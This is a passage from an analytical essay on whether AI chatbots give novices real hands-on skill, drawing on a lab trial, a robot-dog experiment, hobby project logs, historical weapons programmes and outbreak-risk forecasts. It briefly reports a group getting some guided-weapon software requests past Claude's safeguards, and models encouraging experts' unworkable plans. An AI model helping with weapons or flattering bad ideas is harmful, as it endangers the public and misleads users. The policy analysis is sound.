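Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had made a wrong choice that manual skill could not have fixed, and only 17 had a workable plan. Among everyone with a workable plan, 12 of 29 succeeded, or 41%, rather than the 21% that the original scoring implied. With so few people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, since some of those who chose badly would presumably also have made mistakes in the hands-on work.

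Bad advice explains some of the wrong choices. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave incorrect answers on this task, while participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. The best sign that AI helped was therefore in a hands-on task, and the models gave wrong answers at a step that involved no manual work. A simple theory of tacit knowledge would predict nearly the reverse.

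However, the new counts cover only the group with AI, so we can't tell from them how many failures the bad advice caused. The internet-only group did about as well on this task, so people without a chatbot evidently often failed for other reasons.

Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that they also handle badly written prompts much better, which should help beginners. As a rough estimate of the possible effect, suppose that all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed good advice, and that 41% of them had then succeeded. The AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, a rate of 32%, which is nearly double the internet-only group's 18%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, for the reason Rodriguez and colleagues give.

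Even so, such an improvement wouldn't mean that the participants had become more skilled, because the model would have made the better choice for them and they might be no better at making it themselves next time. The trial also couldn't have detected lasting skill, because it ended on the last day of lab work and the AI group had chatbots throughout.

### How long hands-on skills take to learn

SecureBio's scientists have also argued directly against treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. Jia and colleagues divide it into skills that take different amounts of time to learn. Manual techniques take days or weeks. Carrying out a procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common problems. Adapting a procedure to local equipment takes months to years, and diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years.

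They think people can pick up the basic skills fairly easily because training material is plentiful, a few weeks of practice are enough, and many procedures still work despite some mistakes. They also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. That figure shows that the skills are common, but it is weaker evidence that someone could learn them from a screen, since students usually have an instructor in the room.

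Abi Olvera defends the older view in her essay for Second Thoughts. She writes that even moving a small amount of liquid depends on the angle of the tool, the speed of the hand and the thickness of the liquid, and that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Experienced people know that a particular incubator runs hot in warm weather, or smell a spoiled culture before they can see anything wrong. A novice may read in written instructions that they should be gentle without learning how gentle to be.

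A reader who had worked with DNA called this "a slight exaggeration". The reader said that basic hand-eye coordination and some familiarity with the tool are enough for most solutions, and that introductory chemistry courses already teach students about the common measuring errors.

The trial's warm-up task, handling small volumes of liquid accurately, partly supports both sides. So few people could do it at first that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day to let participants move on to other tasks. Most people in both groups eventually passed. Olvera is therefore right that the task is harder than it looks, and Jia and colleagues are right that most beginners learn it within weeks. Their real disagreement is about the sort of judgment that lets someone smell a problem, which the warm-up didn't test.

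According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey's case that AI can put the necessary guidance into words depends on breaking tacit knowledge into separate capabilities. This is plausible for anything like the laser builders' wire. It is less convincing for somatic knowledge, because a swimming teacher can describe every part of a stroke and the pupil will still make mistakes at first. But a beginner who gets good descriptions may need fewer attempts, and many projects don't require expert skill.

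Revill and Jefferson take a middle position. They accept that information technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge, but argue that ignoring tacit knowledge gives a distorted idea of the threat from biotechnology. Their argument also seems right for hobby projects, since forums and videos had already made a lot of know-how easier to find before anyone could ask a chatbot.

The scale that Jia and colleagues propose could also help someone interpret a project log. If a beginner learned to solder in a fortnight, most of that skill probably came from practice rather than the chatbot. If a beginner found a fault of the kind that takes years to learn to diagnose, AI probably made a difference. But the AI probably made the diagnosis, and the beginner may not know how to find the next fault.

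### When the AI does the work itself

For some projects, the share of the work that needs a human is shrinking quickly. When Anthropic ran its robot-dog experiment in August 2025, its best model at the time couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot, as the team without Claude did. By June 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, needed 9 minutes and 35 seconds for the four programming tasks that had taken the faster human team about three hours.

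The researcher in charge plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and moves between tasks. The model wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude had. Its times were fairly consistent over three trials, although it chose an outdated method for detecting the ball and had to work around it.

The model's program lined the robot up behind the ball but still couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People in the first experiment had brought the ball back by hand with a controller, improving with practice as they watched it drift and corrected for it. Like the model, they had failed when they tried to write a program to do it automatically. A researcher with more robotics experience did write one that worked, and Anthropic thinks a current model could probably do the same with more time and some extra software.

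Like the first experiment, these tests left out work such as soldering and hunting for leaks, but they show that a finished project might reveal little about its owner's skill. A beginner could now post a video of a robot dog streaming pictures to a laptop after doing little more than plugging in a cable and approving commands. If they couldn't have connected to the robot without AI, the uplift would be large, even though they would have learned almost nothing about robots.

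The two human teams, by contrast, spent hours on false starts and probably learned something from them, though nobody tested whether they did.

### Testing what the builder has learned

A builder could test this fairly easily. A hobbyist could wait a month after finishing a project and then rebuild one part of it without AI, on video. Or a friend could introduce a harmless fault into the weather station and time the repair. The Virginia engineering course had a similar test, which required every student to demonstrate mastery of at least one component, such as a sensor or a motor, regardless of what their teammates did.

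Passing the test would show that the builder has the skill, but not that the AI taught it. The builder might have learned as much from a forum, or more from struggling alone. The Arduino students who wrote their own programs apparently did learn more that way. To find out whether the AI made a difference, researchers would need to give the same test to people who finished similar projects without AI.

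Of the projects in the logs, Nazoordeen's second fusor comes closest to a repeat of an earlier build. He assembled it much faster than the first, so he had almost certainly learned something, but friends and Claude helped him again. Watching him look for a leak in an unfamiliar vacuum chamber without Claude would be much more informative.

It's also possible that people who use AI learn less from each project but more overall. Someone who learns half as much from each build but finishes three in a year instead of one would learn more over the year. The Arduino experiment couldn't have detected this because it covered a single task, and nobody seems to have followed hobbyists long enough to see whether it happens.

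## What harmless projects can say about dangerous ones

Much of the research on uplift is about whether AI could help someone cause mass harm, and people who want to cause mass harm don't post logs. Anyone who cites a fusor or a home-sequenced genome in that debate assumes that a person who finishes a harmless project with AI could probably finish a harmful one too. That assumption is more reasonable for some parts of a project than for others.

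### Working in the open and working in secret

Nazoordeen could tell dozens of strangers exactly what he was building, ask any shop in the city for a part, and describe his leaks to anyone who might know how to fix them. Someone planning harm would have to consider what each question, purchase and failed test revealed. They could pretend to be a student, but they would have to leave out details that an adviser might need. They also couldn't invite an expert to inspect the result, as Aidan McMillan's mother did.

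In the earlier example, a beginner with a forum and a chatbot had a 60% chance of finishing. If secrecy rules out the forum, that chance falls to 10%. The chatbot then raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, compared with 50% to 60% when the forum is available, so it adds fewer percentage points but doubles the chance instead of raising it by a fifth. With these figures, anyone judging from an open project's log would greatly overestimate a secret builder's chances. If the chatbot could replace most of the forum's advice, though, it would help the secret builder far more than the open one.

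AI companies also try to treat the two kinds of user differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used Claude to write software for guided weapons. The company's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and it later banned the accounts. A hobbyist asking about a faulty sensor is unlikely to be blocked or banned. Participants in the 153-person trial used models that were less likely to refuse them than a malicious member of the public would normally find. However, they were barred from getting outside help, which made the trial more like a secret project than most logged projects are.

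### What held back past weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, has collected oral histories of cold-war biological weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that the programmes' main obstacles were building up tacit knowledge, adapting methods to local conditions and fitting the stages of the work together, rather than access to technology.

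In one of her examples, scientists at a Soviet institute designed a weapon that a factory elsewhere had to produce. The factory had detailed written instructions and samples but took five years to succeed. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years.

She also describes communal knowledge, which a team creates by working together and no single member fully has. When the team breaks up, most of that knowledge disappears. Covert programmes are bad at creating it because precautions against detection make it harder for people to learn from one another. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the mere prospect of an inspection or police visit could make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy documents.

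Most hobby projects are much simpler to organise. A fusor has to work once, on a bench, in front of the person who built it. Rosie's vaccine is a closer comparison because it passed through several stages that needed different skills. But professionals did the later stages, and everyone involved could talk freely. Conyngham's success is therefore weak evidence of whether he could have coordinated the same work in secret.

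According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also believes that even a thorough understanding of civilian work with biological agents doesn't readily become expertise in weapons. In her view, new tools, including AI, create problems that require new expertise to solve.

Her historical cases are a limited guide to AI. The Soviet programme was a large state effort, and a small group with lower ambitions might need far less coordination. The cases also predate chatbots, so they show how hard the work was without AI but can't show how much AI might help. She argues that beginners can't benefit much from AI advice because they can't tell when it is wrong. The wrong choices in the DNA-assembly task support her argument, but a beginner's poor judgment matters less if newer models usually give the right advice.

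### Skills that might carry over

Jia and colleagues disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about how much skill someone intending harm would need. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that some expert judgment is hard to learn but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that written advice won't make a novice an expert, but think that repeated feedback from AI could make some novices "good enough" to pose a threat.

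If they are right, a harmless project could be informative even when its result is mediocre. A log of a beginner learning a basic technique from a screen, recovering from mistakes and continuing for months is evidence about abilities that a harmful project would also need. Fault-finding is much the same whatever the project's purpose. The weapons group in Anthropic's report test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever produced a working weapon.

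Manual skills carry over between fields less well than persistence does. Learning to solder teaches someone almost nothing about keeping cells alive, and a fusor builder's experience with vacuum pumps doesn't help with soldering or cell culture. Logs of electronics projects are therefore weak evidence about biological risk, even if they are excellent evidence that AI helps with electronics.

An attack also requires more than skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related subjects every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them. If few capable people want to attack, making more people capable may add few attackers, though even one could do great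 harm.

In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) object more generally to policy based on imagined worst cases. They want government analysts to have a threat assessment that goes beyond proof of concept before hypothetical AI threats displace existing ones. A hobby log is at best a proof of concept for a different project. Arnold and Mauroni would rather see support for records of real incidents, such as a University of Maryland database on violent groups and unconventional weapons, which lost its US government funding in 2024. The people in such a database are more relevant than those on any maker forum, although it presumably misses anyone who was never caught.

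### How much weight forecasters put on novice skill

The forecasting study that accompanied the 153-person trial roughly measures how much informed people think novice skill matters. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that, in 2028, people would cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion in damage, whether through a laboratory accident or an attack. The forecasters also considered what they would predict if someone repeated the trial with newer models and got various results.

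| Imagined success rate on the core tasks | Median forecast of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% with AI, 5% with only the internet | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold gain for novices would therefore slightly more than double the median forecast. If forecasters thought the risk was proportional to novice success, the median would rise fivefold, to 1.5%.

The three medians are close to a straight line that starts at about 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each extra point of novice success. If the line holds, about two-thirds of the 0.3% would remain even if no novice could do the tasks, perhaps because of accidents, states and trained people. This interpretation is rough, since a line through three medians needn't describe any one forecaster's reasoning. Novices may also not account for all of the rise to 0.7%, because a model that helps beginners that much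 would probably help trained people too, and forecasters may have allowed for this.

An increase of 0.4 percentage points is still serious. If the outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would amount to 400 expected deaths in one year.

The trial's actual result changed opinions less. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They cut their estimates of novices' chances of completing a longer laboratory procedure by much more, so they evidently thought most of the risk depended on other things.

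The original forecasts also varied widely. The middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, though this narrowed after the forecasters saw the result and one another's answers. If even a trial with a fivefold effect would only about double the median forecast, one verified log of a harmless build should hardly move it.

### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some researchers think that trials of novices will reveal a danger too late, because people with training benefit from AI sooner. Trained people can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, so a model may be useful to them while it still misleads beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices for this reason. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, an article from May 2026, reports that Cassidy Nelson of the Centre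 for Long-Term Resilience is particularly worried about people with some expertise.

Figures in the same article fit this argument. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, but the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have used weaker models, which would explain part of the gap, but they probably still failed to get everything the AI could offer.

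An invented example shows how an expert's advantage over a novice could change as models improve. Suppose a project involves ten decisions, and AI gives the right advice on each one 70% of the time. A novice who always follows it has about a 3% chance of getting all ten right. An expert who catches and corrects half the mistakes has about a 20% chance. If the AI improves to giving the right advice 90% of the time, the novice's chance rises to about 35% and the expert's to about 60%.

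These are success rates with AI, so they don't measure uplift by themselves. If the expert would have had a 50% chance alone and the novice no chance, the better model adds ten percentage points for the expert and 35 for the novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed and breadth than new abilities. People can therefore agree that experts are more dangerous with AI and still disagree about who gains more from it.

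Novices also far outnumber experts. If there were 1,000 novices for every expert, and the same tiny share of each group wanted to cause harm, raising the novices' success rate by 0.1 percentage points would add as many successes as raising the experts' rate by 100 points. However, the share who would seriously try may differ between the groups, and experts may already have access to a laboratory.

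Real cases of misuse give some support to the concern about experts. All five biology cases in Anthropic's report involved working scientists, though the company does not assert that any of them intended harm. Anthropic had aimed its safeguards on older models mostly at novices. But it chose the cases because they were notable, so, like a collection of impressive logs, they can't show whether experts or novices gain more. In one case, Anthropic judged that the AI's help was limited and mainly clerical, partly because the company's safeguards had restricted the person to weaker models.

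Experiments with experts have mostly tested planning. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Anthropic found that people with doctorates worked faster and wrote better plans with its models than with only the internet, but every plan contained errors that would have made it fail. The model often encouraged experts' unworkable ideas, so expertise evidently doesn't protect people from all bad advice.

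The article also noted that the field lacked good data on whether AI helps experts more than novices. No hands-on trial with experts seems to have appeared since. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up to its 153-person trial for later in 2026, but there was no sign of published results by early December.

The closest new study is *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (September 2026). Researchers watched ten specialists, mostly doctoral students, use the AI system Claude Science to analyse their own data. The specialists worked at a computer, and the study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't measure hands-on uplift.

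Experts are harder to compare than novices because their experience varies so much. Researchers could address this by having each expert do two similar laboratory tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's two results. Half the experts would start with AI. Researchers would still need many experts and pairs of equally difficult tasks.

### What skilled amateurs could add

Logs by skilled amateurs might fill a small part of this gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that an expert in one field may use AI to work in a neighbouring one, much as Conyngham did, and a trial that recruits only complete beginners will miss such people. Joe Torres, who helped run the 153-person trial, says his team is especially interested in "AI power users", a description that fits Nazoordeen.

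Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would like policy to draw on observation of scientists using AI, including what they can do with it, what goes wrong and how they deal with it. A skilled amateur's log could contain the same information if it included the AI transcripts. Studying such logs would be cheaper than recruiting professionals, and the projects could be harmless.

The missing comparison is an even bigger problem here than for beginners, because a skilled amateur is more likely to have succeeded without AI. An experienced electronics hobbyist also isn't a substitute for an experienced virologist. The logs would be more useful for testing whether experience helps people notice bad advice, which is central to the argument about experts. Researchers could ask beginners and experienced hobbyists to build the same weather station with the same chatbot, then count how much of its wrong advice each group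 followed. If the experienced builders followed as much of it as the beginners, the claim that experts benefit first would look weaker, at least for electronics.
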